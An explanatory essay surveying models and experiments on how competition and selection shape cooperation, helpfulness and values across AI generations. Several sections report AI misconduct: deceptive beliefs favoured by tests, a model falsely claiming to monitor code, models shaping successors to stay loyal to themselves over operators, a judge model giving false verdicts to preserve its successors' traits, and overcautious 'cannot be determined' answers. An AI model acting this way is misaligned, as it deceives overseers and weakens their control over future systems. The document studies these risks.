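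### Why long-run growth rewards insurance

A companion paper, *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026), explains the principle with a starker case. The environment rewards AI copies that complete their task in 80% of generations, and copies that follow a rule of conduct instead in the other 20%. Copies that take the wrong action leave no successors.

A single copy does best by always completing the task, which succeeds 80% of the time. But if every copy does this, the lineage dies out the first time the environment rewards conduct, so its chance of surviving ten generations is only 11%. The lineage grows fastest in the long run if 80% of its copies complete the task and 20% follow the rule, though each copy then succeeds only 68% of the time. If each successful copy leaves two successors, this mixed lineage becomes about seven times as large after eight generations that reward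 the task and two that reward conduct.

Diversification helps a lineage because all its copies face the same risk at the same time. If each copy faced a separate risk, some would always survive, and the lineage would not need to diversify.

Failures in Lo and Zhao's model need not wipe out a lineage, but the same logic applies. Suppose that p = 0.02, c = 0.05 and s = 0.9, and that AI systems cannot restore themselves. In 100 AI generations, we would expect 98 normal generations and two with shared failures. The table compares three lineages that start at the same size.

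| Share of instances that help | Growth in a normal generation, relative to no help | Size after a failure, relative to no help | Relative size after 100 generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 28% | 0.986 | 3.2 | 2.6 |
| All | 0.95 | 9 | 0.53 |

The lineage in which 28% of instances help loses 1.4% of its growth in each normal generation, but its advantage during two failures more than makes up for this loss. If all instances helped, the extra protection would not be worth the growth given up. There is a 13% chance that no failure occurs in the 100 generations, in which case the lineage without any help would be about four times as large as the one with 28%.

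### The favoured share of helpful behaviour

If a share f of a lineage's instances help, its long-run growth rate is

p log[(1 − s)h_H + h_A + f(2s − 1)h_H] + (1 − p) log[m(1 − fc)]

The first term rises with f because more instances get restored after a failure. The second falls with f because help costs resources. Setting the derivative to zero gives the share with the fastest growth:

f* = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s)/(2s − 1) − (1 − p)(h_A/h_H)/(2s − 1)

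If the result is negative, the favoured share is zero, and if it is above 1, every instance helps. Lo and Zhao name the three parts:

- The *hedge*, p/c, is the value of insurance. It rises when failures are more common and falls when help costs more.
- *Leakage* is the restoration that people give to self-directed instances by mistake.
- *Substitution* is the lineage's own ability to recover, which makes human help less valuable.

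With p = 0.02, c = 0.05 and s = 0.9, the hedge is 40% and leakage subtracts 12 percentage points, leaving 28%. Each 10% of human restoration capacity that AI systems can match through self-repair subtracts another 12 points, so helpful behaviour disappears once they can restore about 23% of what people can.

| Accuracy of human help (s) | No self-repair | Self-repair at 10% of human capacity | At 20% | At 40% |
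|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 40% | 30% | 20% | 1% |
| 90% | 28% | 16% | 3% | 0 |
| 80% | 7% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 75% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

So at these values, even perfectly directed restoration supports a share of at most 40%, and it supports none if accuracy is below about 78%.

In 1863, the writer Samuel Butler suggested that machines would treat people kindly because they would depend on us. In the model, however much AI depends on people, the favoured share is zero if people restore all systems alike. Helpful systems may make people richer and better able to repair AI, but self-directed competitors benefit just as much without helping.

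The low shares also depend on the assumption that people give instances nothing in normal times. Suppose people instead give the instances they judge helpful extra resources worth a fraction B of an instance's normal earnings. With s = 0.9, a helpful instance gets this reward 80 percentage points more often than a self-directed one. If (2s − 1)B is at least c, the reward covers the cost of helping, and competition favours full helpfulness. In the example, this requires B to be at least 6.25%. Smaller rewards still raise the favoured share because they add to the insurance value of helping. When AI cannot repair itself, a 2% reward raises the share from 28% to 47%, and a 4% reward raises it to 99%.

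This seems to me the most useful practical result.

Regular payment for helping humans is a much stronger incentive than the promise of rescue after a rare failure, and it works even if AI systems can repair themselves.

### What faster replacement changes

When people help all systems alike, a fully helpful lineage grows 5% less than a self-directed one in each normal generation, and it recovers none of that loss when failures occur. The loss compounds with every generation, as copying errors do.

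| AI generations | Size of the helpful lineage, relative to the self-directed one |
|---|---|
| 25 | 28% |
| 50 | 8% |
| 100 | 0.7% |
| 120 | 0.2% |

After 25 years, the helpful lineage would keep more than a quarter of its relative size if there were one AI generation a year, but less than a hundredth if there were four.

The length of an AI generation can also matter when people direct their help well. A 2% chance of failure in each three-month generation amounts to an average of one failure every 12 or 13 years. If generations lasted a year instead, failures at the same rate would occur in about 8% of them. If help still took up 5% of each generation's resources, the favoured share would rise from 28% to 100%. But if the resources used for help in each generation were proportional to its length, the hedge p/c would hardly change. Nobody has measured which of these assumptions is closer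 to the truth.

### When AI systems need people less

So far, the lineage's ability to repair itself has required no resources. Lo and Zhao also let a lineage devote resources to self-repair. In the example, devoting 1% of resources to helping people brings restoration worth 16% of human capacity. If the same 1% would bring more restoration through self-repair, the lineage that grows fastest devotes nothing to people. The change is abrupt. Just above this threshold, the lineage still devotes about 1.4% of its resources to insurance, but all of it now goes to self-repair.

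Growth in the AI population can have the same effect without any new technology. Suppose people can restore a fixed number of instances after a failure, and AI systems start with self-repair worth 3% of the human help available to each instance. The favoured share is then 24%. If the AI population doubles, the human help available to each instance halves, and the favoured share falls to 20%. It falls to 13% after a second doubling and to zero after a third.

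Whether the loss is permanent depends on whether AI can keep growing without people. Lo and Zhao's condition is that

p log h_A + (1 − p) log m > 0

An AI population that grew by 50% in each normal generation and lost 97% of its instances in each failure would easily meet the condition for unlimited growth at p = 0.02. If the condition is not met, the AI population cannot grow without limit, and helpful behaviour may return once a failure has made AI scarce again.

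This creates a problem for growth without more people, because most of the growth models need the stock of AI hardware to grow much faster than the human population, which spreads human help ever more thinly. However, the result applies only to help that people have to divide up, such as replacing damaged chips. In another version of the model, Lo and Zhao treat restoration like a software patch, which can repair any number of copies.

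### Who pays for judging AI systems

Directing help accurately takes work, because someone has to find out which systems are helpful. If everyone benefits from helpful AI, each person does best by leaving this work to others. Economists call such a benefit a public good.

In the example, if careful people direct their help with 90% accuracy and everyone else helps at random, at least 69% of people must be careful before competition favours any helpful behaviour. If careful people gain nothing extra from their effort, their share of the population falls until helpful behaviour disappears. If they do gain something extra, carefulness can spread, but only once enough people are already careful. When too few are, AI systems have little reason to help, and careful people get little in return.

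Lo and Zhao treat carefulness as an inherited human trait, so the share of careful people changes only from one human generation to the next. That is a slow and rather unlikely way for society to stop evaluating AI. Free riding by companies and governments is a more immediate problem, because a company can stop paying for evaluations next year and still benefit from its competitors' work. But institutions can solve this problem faster than evolution could, for example by funding evaluations through taxes.

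### Enough help for people to survive

Even if competition favours some help, people may need more. In the model, helpful activity raises the growth rate of the human population and self-directed activity lowers it, and both effects get stronger as AI becomes more abundant relative to people. If the human population would otherwise be roughly constant, it avoids decline in the long run only if the helpful share is above

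harm / (harm + benefit)

where "harm" is the effect of self-directed activity and "benefit" the effect of the same amount of helpful activity. If they are equally large, people need a helpful share of 50%, more than restoration alone can support in the example. A share of 28% is enough only if the harm is less than about 38% of the benefit.

If AI can outgrow the human population without human help, and too small a share of AI systems helps people, the human population eventually shrinks towards zero. The two populations can also reinforce each other, because more people can restore more AI systems, which makes helping people more worthwhile. Helping becomes less worthwhile as the human population shrinks. The outcome then depends heavily on when failures occur by chance. Human growth became secure in 52% of simulated histories with the same starting point.

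An AI population that cannot repair itself is less dangerous than one that can. If it harms people enough to reduce their numbers, fewer people can repair it, so fewer of its instances come back after each failure and the harm falls too. Under Lo and Zhao's assumptions, it cannot drive the human population to zero.

To test how demanding the requirement is, Lo and Zhao drew 400,000 sets of values at random, with failure probabilities from 0.1% to 5% and costs from 2% to 50%. They assumed no self-repair and no rewards in normal times. The favoured share reached the level people need in only 2.4% of the draws. A reward of 20% in normal times raised this to 36%, and more favourable ranges for failures, costs, accuracy and the required share raised it to 99.7%. Because no data exist for most of these values, the results are more useful for identifying which conditions matter than for estimating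 the odds of survival.

### Why cooperation can fade after control ends

As long as people control which AI systems companies may run, they can restrict self-directed systems enough to make helping the better strategy, without relying on rescue and rewards. But evaluations are sometimes wrong, so strict penalties also hit some helpful systems. Penalties that are too weak leave self-directed behaviour the better strategy, while penalties that are too strong can cause competition to favour systems that only look helpful or that avoid the evaluation. If evaluations are too inaccurate, there may be no penalty that avoids both problems.

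Control changes which systems are common, but not which ones grow fastest after control ends. The helpful share then moves towards f*, whatever it was before. If people no longer direct their help, f* is zero.

The change can take a long time. Suppose nearly all systems are fully helpful when control ends and a self-directed lineage is 1% as large. With undirected help, the self-directed lineage takes about 92 AI generations on average to catch up, or 23 years at four generations a year. With 90% accuracy, a lineage with the favoured share of 28% takes about 290 generations to overtake the fully helpful one. Good behaviour in the first years after control ends would therefore be weak evidence that it will last. The delay also gives people time to introduce rewards, though introducing them beforehand is safer.

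Selection can only favour types of system that exist. If every lineage that remains when control ends helps humans at least 60% of the time, the share of time spent helping cannot fall below 60% until a developer, an AI system or an accident creates a less helpful lineage. Preventing such lineages from arising may be easier than outcompeting them later.

Control also requires people who can manage without AI. Lo and Zhao model this independence as insurance too: it lowers people's reproduction in normal times but protects them when AI fails. Faster replacement of AI now has the opposite effect from before, because a failure becomes more likely within one human generation. If independence lowers reproduction by 30% and each AI generation has a 0.2% chance of failure, selection favours independence in 16% of people at 25 AI generations per human generation, and in 71% at 120. These figures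 rest on the extreme assumption that people who depend on AI have no children in a human generation with a failure.

### Do copies of one system act independently?

The mixed strategy works only if some instances of a lineage help while others do not. At the opposite extreme, all instances of a lineage take the same action in any one generation.

Such a lineage cannot reduce its risk by mixing helpful and unhelpful behaviour, so competition favours either full helpfulness or none. With the values of the main example, the favoured share of helpful behaviour drops from 28% to zero. If people judged AI systems with 93% accuracy instead of 90%, it would rise to 100%. The prediction of a modest but stable amount of help is therefore fragile, and small differences in this accuracy could decide the outcome.

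In practice, a developer may restore a whole model family from a backup, restarting every copy regardless of what each one did. An individual copy then gains nothing from having helped, unless the developer's decision to restart depends on the whole family's record.

### People, births and GDP

The formula for f* does not depend on how AI affects the human population, but the results on survival do. Lo and Zhao assume this effect rather than deriving it from wages, prices or consumption. Even its direction is uncertain. Families tend to get smaller as incomes rise, so AI that made people much better off might lower the number of births, which would count as harm in the model.

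The model tracks the numbers of people and AI instances, not GDP. If AI systems mostly produced chips and power plants for more AI systems, total output could keep growing while the human population shrank, and output per person could even rise sharply. The human population could also stay constant and safe while output hardly grew. We therefore can't infer whether competition will favour helping people from a forecast of explosive growth, or how fast the economy will grow from Lo and Zhao's results.

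### What developers can choose

Developers can choose much of what an AI system inherits, which was also the main objection to Hanson's view of AI systems as descendants. The LessWrong post *selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient* compares AI training to selective breeding rather than natural selection, because developers decide what environment a model learns in. Dog breeders have produced animals that serve people well but would do badly in the wild.

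The comparison weakens Hendrycks's argument as long as developers are in charge, but developers still have to compete for customers. *Moloch's Bargain* (2025) tested the effect of such competition in simulated sales, elections and social media, where gains in performance came with misaligned behaviour.

Brennan and colleagues examine how a developer might make good conduct last. A fixed weighting of task and conduct fails when the stakes are high, because a valuable enough task outweighs any finite penalty for bad conduct. A system that learns from experience can instead match what people reward in each situation, a process they call *socialization*.

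Later training can undo this socialization. For example, a system might keep count of 1,000 past decisions, in 800 of which people rewarded good conduct. If the developer then trains it only on completing tasks, the count of other decisions will match those 800 after 600 more. With ten times as much earlier experience of the same kind, it would take 6,000. Deeper socialization therefore lasts longer, but a system that remembers only recent decisions loses much of this protection. Individual violations can also occur long before the two counts are equal.

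A developer could forbid some actions outright, with rules that later experience cannot change. But experience then cannot correct a mistaken rule, so prohibitions make most sense where a single violation would be disastrous and the right rule is clear.

### When AI systems design their successors

Developers lose some of this choice if AI systems design their own successors. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) models this as a branching tree in which each program proposes new programs. People cannot control what a program proposes, but they decide how much compute its successors get. Harris calls this amount the program's *fitness*.

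Biological mutations are small and random, whereas an AI system might design a successor that has little in common with itself. A program's long-run success then depends on how well all of its descendants do, and a program with high fitness can have a line of ever worse successors. Harris proves that average fitness need not rise. It does approach the highest level the programs can reach if fitness has an upper limit and every program has at least some fixed chance of producing a "locked" copy that only ever copies itself. Locked copies preserve what earlier generations achieved.

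High fitness is good for people only if they give compute to the right systems. Suppose they allocate it by how useful each system seems, with real usefulness contributing up to 10 points and deception up to 2. In Harris's model, evolution then maximises both. An equally useful but honest system scores 10 instead of 12, so after 25 generations its lineage is about 1% as large as the deceptive system's, if the two started equal. Eicher (2026) similarly treats alignment tests as a selection pressure that can favour deceptive beliefs in a population of models.

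Harris suggests allocating compute by objective criteria, such as performance on a well-defined computing task. Systems could still exploit flaws in the task, but they would gain nothing from deceiving people. This conflicts with Lo and Zhao's approach, which relies on people to recognise helpful systems and reward them. Many of the services people most need from AI are also hard to score automatically. Harris's result assumes that usefulness and deception evolve independently, and the model leaves out communication between AI systems and any response to how people behave. If deception made a system less useful, or if people learned to detect it, deceptive systems could lose their advantage.

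A wrong target does more damage when AI systems search for improvements themselves. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) compares three kinds of evolution. In Darwinian evolution, systems inherit fixed behaviour and the better ones spread. In Lamarckian evolution, they also pass on what they learn. In agent-directed evolution, they generate several variants of themselves, test them and keep the best. If learning works well enough, systems adapt faster under Lamarckian than Darwinian evolution, and fastest under agent-directed evolution.

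They measure the cost of bad behaviour as lost growth per generation:

q log(q/f) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − f))

where q is how often the environment rewards an action and f is how often systems take it. In the earlier example, q is 0.8 for completing the task, so a lineage that completes it 80% of the time loses nothing. Now suppose a faulty evaluator has a target of 95%. As the lineage moves towards that target, its measured performance improves while its growth factor falls, eventually by 13% in every generation. Testing more variants only gets it there sooner.

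Natural selection can eventually correct the error, because lineages with the wrong behaviour grow more slowly. But this may take many generations, and selection favours whatever helps AI systems spread, which may not be what people wanted from the evaluator.

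## What experiments show about cooperation across AI generations

Lo and Zhao's theory depends on quantities that nobody has measured, such as how accurately people reward helpful systems, and nobody has observed 25 real AI generations. Researchers can instead let copies of one language model compete and have newcomers inherit instructions from the winners, which gives ten or even 2,000 simulated generations. They can also compare models that a company released one after another, but this gives only a few generations, though real ones.

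In the simulations with language models, the weights never change. Only text, such as a strategy or a set of instructions, passes from one generation to the next. These experiments can therefore show how competition changes what people and AI agents ask a model to do, but not what happens when a developer trains a new model.

### Agents that inherit a strategy

In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) give twelve copies of the same model 10 units of a resource each. In every round the agents meet in pairs, and one decides how much to give the other, which receives double. No two agents meet twice, so agents can't return favours directly, but the giver sees how generous the other agent was in its last turn as giver. After 12 rounds the six richest agents survive. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies and write their own, and then the game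 starts again. The experiment runs for ten generations.

Each agent ends with 10 units if nobody gives anything, and the average is 30,720 if everyone always gives everything. But any single agent does better by keeping its own units while the others give.

With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, cooperation rose over the generations in three runs out of five. With GPT-4o, it started low and fell in all five. A typical Claude agent's opening gift was 40% in the first generation and 62% in the tenth, while a typical GPT-4o agent's fell from 20% to 6%. The outcome may depend heavily on how generous the first generation is. First-generation Claude agents gave 50% to 54% on average in the three runs where cooperation rose, and 44% and 47% in the other two. Five runs are too few to be sure that there is a threshold between these levels.

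Vallinder and Hughes also let agents spend some of their own resources to reduce another agent's. This option made the Claude agents richer on average. Gemini 1.5 Flash agents used it in 14% of encounters and became much poorer.

It is unclear how much of this is due to selection. In the best Claude run, new agents often wrote more generous strategies than the survivors they had learned from, while in the best GPT-4o run they wrote less generous ones. If a model tends to change inherited strategies in one direction, the norm will drift that way even without selection.

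### Selection or rewriting?

In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) added the missing control. Twenty copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered long arithmetic questions for 25 rounds. They differed only in their system prompt, the standing instructions that a model reads before each task. Each agent started with 1,000 units of money and earned 100 per answer. When an agent went bankrupt, a new one replaced it, with a rewritten version of a successful agent's prompt.

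In one market, a wrong answer costs 500, so an agent has to be right 80% of the time to break even. In the other, wrong answers cost nothing but each token costs 1, so an agent has to answer in 100 tokens or fewer. The control has no money, and two agents disappear at random each round, so rewriting continues but success doesn't affect which agents remain.

| | Accuracy, first round | Accuracy, last round | Tokens per answer, first round | Tokens per answer, last round |
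|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers cost money | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| Tokens cost money | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| Control | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

The rise in the control is not statistically significant with only ten runs. If it is real, rewriting alone would account for about half of the improvement in the first market, which would make it more plausible that rewriting also caused much of the change in the donor game.

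The collapse in the second market was different because selection there worked against the direction of rewriting. Nobody penalised accuracy, but agents that showed their working used more tokens and went bankrupt, and prompts such as "You are a silent calculator" took over. In eight of the ten runs, every agent in the final round descended from a single founder.

None of the agents knew how the market paid them, and none received any feedback, so they could not have planned this. It is an example of the selection Hendrycks describes. However, the customers in this market pay the same for a wrong answer as for a right one. Real customers who noticed the wrong answers would leave, so the result applies best to work that nobody checks.

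### Hundreds of agents in one group

An agent can also harm people by doing exactly what its user wants. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, simulate 512 users who each choose one of three models and tell it to be either selfish or public-spirited. The models write 9,216 strategies in advance, first as text and then as code, so running 2,000 generations a hundred times takes little compute.

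In each generation, the agents play in groups, and then each user looks at one other user's results and may copy that user's choice of model and instructions. Success has a fairly mild effect on copying. A user copies an equally successful user half the time, and the largest possible gap in success raises this to only 73%.

The agents play three games. In the first, contributions to a public good double in value, and the group shares them equally. In the second, everyone benefits if at least half the group contributes to preventing a disaster. In the third, agents harvest a resource that regrows only if they leave enough of it. The table shows the average over the last 100 generations. Welfare is 0% at the worst total outcome the game allows and 100% at the best.

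| Game | Public-spirited users, groups of 4 | Public-spirited users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public good | 40% | 11% | 65% | 4% |
| Preventing a disaster | 18% | 9% | 57% | 23% |
| Shared resource | 56% | 19% | 91% | 15% |

Willis and colleagues suggest that small groups help because some happen to consist entirely of public-spirited agents, and those groups do much better than the others. In the public goods game, some of the difference between small and large groups comes from the rules, since a contributor gets back half of what it puts in in a group of four but only 3% in a group of 64.

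In Willis and colleagues' study, a generation is only a chance for users to copy each other. That could come every week, so 2,000 generations could pass much faster than the 500 to 2,000 years they would take in Lo and Zhao's terms. Willis and colleagues present their results as the direction in which competition pushes, and don't say how long the change would take.

People usually solve such problems by knowing who they are dealing with, talking and agreeing on rules, but the agents in these games are anonymous and can do neither of the last two. In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025) let agents punish each other, learn from richer neighbours and vote on a written norm for a shared resource. They found that punishment and learning from others can produce cooperation with several models, though some sustain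 it better than others. They also hid the payoffs from the agents because a model that sees a familiar game may repeat the textbook answer from its training data, which is a fair worry about all the games in this section. But their agents do not replace one another, so we do not know whether a norm that one generation votes for would last into the next.

### Tests as a selection pressure

Developers choose between AI systems partly by test results, and not usually by how rich the systems get in a game. *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (Eicher, 2026) models selection by test results numerically, without running any language models. Each simulated AI model holds a set of beliefs, and each belief has a test score that evaluators can see and a true value that they cannot. AI models with higher test scores leave more successors. A belief is deceptive if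 it scores well but does harm.

When test scores and true value are unrelated, a quarter of beliefs are deceptive at the start and about 35% after selection. When they match perfectly, none are. In between, the starting share is

1/4 − arcsin(ρ) / 2π

where ρ (rho) is the correlation between score and value. Even at a correlation of 0.8, this gives 10%.

Another version draws beliefs from three clusters, one benign, one neutral and one deceptive. When 10% of beliefs came from the deceptive cluster, 32% of the final beliefs were deceptive. Selection did not produce the whole increase, because some beliefs in the neutral cluster also score well and do harm.

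Eicher then tried several remedies:

- Evaluators who got steadily better at recognising true value reduced the share of deceptive beliefs by about 4 percentage points, but average test scores fell too.
- Tests that adapted to target common deceptive beliefs made things slightly worse when used alone, because average true value fell.
- Both remedies together, along with random new beliefs in each generation, raised true value and cut the share of deceptive beliefs by about 9 points.

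Eicher concludes that the combination significantly improved all three measures, but test scores stayed level (p = 0.55). New beliefs alone raised test scores, so they may have offset the loss from the stricter evaluators. Eicher did not test the remedies in pairs, so two of the three might have been enough.

These results all depend on assumptions about how scores correlate with true value, which nobody knows for a real AI model. Still, the simulation suggests that a developer that improves only one part of its testing may gain little.

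### Newer models in the same game

Comparing real models avoids the main weakness of the simulations, because the weights do change. Zúñiga Bolívar (May 2026) repeated an earlier experiment by Willis and others with newer models. In the experiment, two agents play a prisoner's dilemma 1,000 times in a row. Each model writes 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies. Twelve agents then compete, and more successful types gradually replace the others until only one is left.

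When the strategies started in equal numbers, cooperative ones won most often in 10 of 12 combinations of model and prompt, and neutral ones narrowly led in the other two. The table shows how often *aggressive* strategies took over for two older models and their successors.

| Starting conditions | If success made no difference | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-4o | GPT-5.4 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
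| Equal numbers | 33% | 4% | 2% | 14% | 2% |
| Equal numbers, after each model revises its strategies | 33% | 16% | 23% | 19% | 4% |
| Aggressive majority | 67% | 36% | 12% | 66% | 22% |
| Aggressive majority, and 10% of moves go wrong | 67% | 41% | 60% | 59% | 52% |

The OpenAI successor did better than its predecessor in every row. The Anthropic successor did much better than its predecessor against an aggressive majority, but worse when moves could go wrong. A single test can therefore be misleading about whether a new model is more cooperative than the old one.

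Cooperation also won partly because the models were bad at aggression. GPT-5.4 Mini's aggressive strategies earned less than half as much as its cooperative ones. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 revised its strategies, the aggressive ones earned 91% as much as the cooperative ones. A more capable successor might close the gap, and cooperation would then lose its advantage without any change in the model's values.

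Zúñiga Bolívar concludes that the company behind a model predicts the outcome better than the model's generation does. The evidence is mixed. Under the simplest conditions, aggressive strategies won 2% of the time for one of Google's two models and 14% for the other. Each company's model also turned its own strategies into code, so differences in programming skill could look like differences in cooperation.

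These results look more hopeful than those for groups of 64 but do not contradict them. In a repeated game between two agents, a cooperator can punish the other for cheating, but in a large anonymous group it can only stop contributing, which hurts everyone.

### Do values change between releases?

In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked each of 106 models 150,000 survey questions and compared the answers with those of about 95,000 people in the World Values Survey. They placed each model and person on ten scales, such as security, tradition and concern for others.

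In the GPT, Qwen and Llama families, values shifted from one release to the next, and the answers of later models clustered more tightly than those of early ones. But the models' values did not move steadily closer to human values. GPT-3.5 was 1.08 units from the human average, GPT-4o 0.95, GPT-4.1 1.03 and GPT-5 0.97, while people are on average 0.53 units from it. GPT-5's answers were also more spread out than GPT-3.5's, so most of the tightening since GPT-2 seems to have happened early.

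This is fairly good evidence that values do not simply carry over from one AI generation to the next, but it doesn't show why. Developers train each new model partly from scratch and sometimes change their goals for it, so a shift may be deliberate rather than a copying error. Training models to follow instructions moved the values of some model families towards the human average and those of others away from it, which suggests that the training method matters a great deal.

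Survey answers are also weak evidence of how a model will behave. The models often changed their answers when the researchers described a different situation, especially one involving social norms or hierarchy. A model that rates honesty highly in a questionnaire may still hide a mistake at work.

### Better on some tests, worse on others

Tests run for developers come closer to measuring how models behave. *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* reports tests that Apollo Research, a safety organisation, ran before OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025. GPT-5 still deceived people in some scenarios, but less often than o3, an earlier OpenAI model.

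Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic released in 2026, was better than earlier versions in some ways and worse in others. Anthropic reported that it was the first model to get a perfect score on a test of whether a model passes on results it has reason to doubt. However, *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* points out that on a standard test of bias, accuracy on questions with a clear answer fell from 88% to 81% to 72% across recent versions. The model had become too cautious rather than more prejudiced, and answered "cannot be determined" even when there was a clear answer.

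The same post describes a setback in how the model handled conversations about mental health. The problems appeared mainly when the model ran without a system prompt, and Anthropic dealt with them by strengthening the prompt in its own app. Some of a model's good behavior can therefore come from its instructions rather than its training. A successor does not inherit that behavior unless the developer supplies the instructions again and checks that they still work.

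Models that scored well on tests still sometimes behaved badly at work. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, Mowshowitz reviews cases from Anthropic's report in which the model fell short of a human researcher, mostly by making things up, ignoring instructions or skipping easy checks. In one case, the model claimed to be monitoring code changes when it was not. These are examples rather than rates, so we cannot use them to compare Opus 4.8 with its predecessors. Honest reporting of one's own work is much closer to what people mean by a norm than a donation in a game is, but there is hardly any public data on how it changes between releases.

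Comparing successive versions of a model may also get harder. OpenAI found that by the end of one kind of training, models in some scenarios reasoned so elaborately about tests and rewards that researchers could not easily tell whether a model believed it was in a test. If a new version misbehaves less in tests than the old one, it may have better values or just be better at recognising tests.

### What models choose for a successor

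People still decide how to train the next AI generation, and companies revise their written standards for it. Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* notes that OpenAI writes its standard for models up to three months ahead, though Forethought expects these choices to influence much later models. But AI systems already help with much of the training work, so researchers have begun to ask them what kind of successor they would build.

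*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) includes 4,174 questions about high-stakes situations. In one, a model is designing its successor. It can make the new model share the goals the developers wrote down, or make the new model loyal to the old model's values while appearing to follow the developers.

Researchers trained four versions of a small model from scratch, changing only the training text about AI. The table shows how often each version chose the harmful option across large sets of questions, not just the one about successors.

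| Training text | Questions with matching training documents | Questions on new material |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus stories of AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus stories of AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

Each question has two options, so 45% is close to guessing, and the first row is weak evidence about the model's values. The last row is more informative because documents that made up only about 1% of the training text greatly changed the answers, even on material those documents did not cover. The difference remained after the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant, when the rates were 34% for ordinary text and 9% for text with good examples.

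So what people and AI systems write about AI today may affect how the next generation behaves, as with the Bing chatbot's hostile character. Developers can also use this effect to shape behavior with fairly little loss of ability, since the extra documents lowered average scores on standard ability tests by at most 4 percentage points.

Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, looked at successors more directly. They trained each of five open models to describe itself in one of several ways, for example as its weights, a single running process, its whole model family, or its goal. The 1,200 short training dialogues for each description contained no wishes, plans or value judgements.

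They then told the model that it had built a more capable successor and would soon be retired. The model could make the successor follow the operator, be a continuation of the old model, or put the old model's instructions above the operator's.

| How the model describes itself | Follows the operator | Continues the old model | Obeys the old model first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original models | 96% | 4% | 0% |
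| Its weights | 85% | 11% | 4% |
| One running process | 86% | 10% | 4% |
| Its model family | 43% | 48% | 8% |
| Its goal | 46% | 44% | 10% |
| Its preferences | 41% | 43% | 17% |

The models changed their choice mainly when they could see a successor as themselves. A model that identifies with its weights has little to gain from shaping a successor, because the successor will have different weights, but one that identifies with its model family or goal can survive in the next version.

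Identifying with a family also made models more willing to be shut down in favour of an identical copy. They accepted this 74% of the time, compared with 47% for the original models. This complicates Salib and Goldstein's argument about trade, because concern for its successors gives a system a reason to keep the peace but may also lead it to build successors that serve its own ends.

The results come from multiple-choice questions about imaginary situations, and none of the models had tools or trained anything. Hao and Ho also trained each version only once, so chance could explain part of the differences, although the pattern was similar across five models. The original models' 96% is the better guide to how models without this extra training answer such a question.

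### Models that think about later versions

A model can influence its successors without designing them, because developers often train new versions on what earlier ones did. In October 2026, Apollo Research reported that during training, GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, occasionally considered without prompting how its actions would shape future models. It seemed to be protecting goals it thought its developers wanted, but Apollo warns that the same reasoning could protect bad goals.

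The forum post *Training agents on the aftermath of their actions* gives a second-hand account of an Anthropic experiment, which suggests that a model's beliefs about how its actions will affect later versions can change what it does. Claude had to judge whether another copy of Claude had complied with an instruction. The copy had refused. When the researchers told the judge that a correct verdict would make later versions less likely to refuse, Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong verdict 74.4% of the time. When they said it would make later versions more likely to refuse, and changed nothing else, the rate fell to 3.3%.

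If the account is accurate, the model was willing to give a false verdict to preserve a trait in its successors. The trait was a refusal, which people might well want to keep. But the developer would have unknowingly trained the next version on false labels and had less control over which traits to keep. That is a problem for any plan in which one AI generation grades the training of the next.
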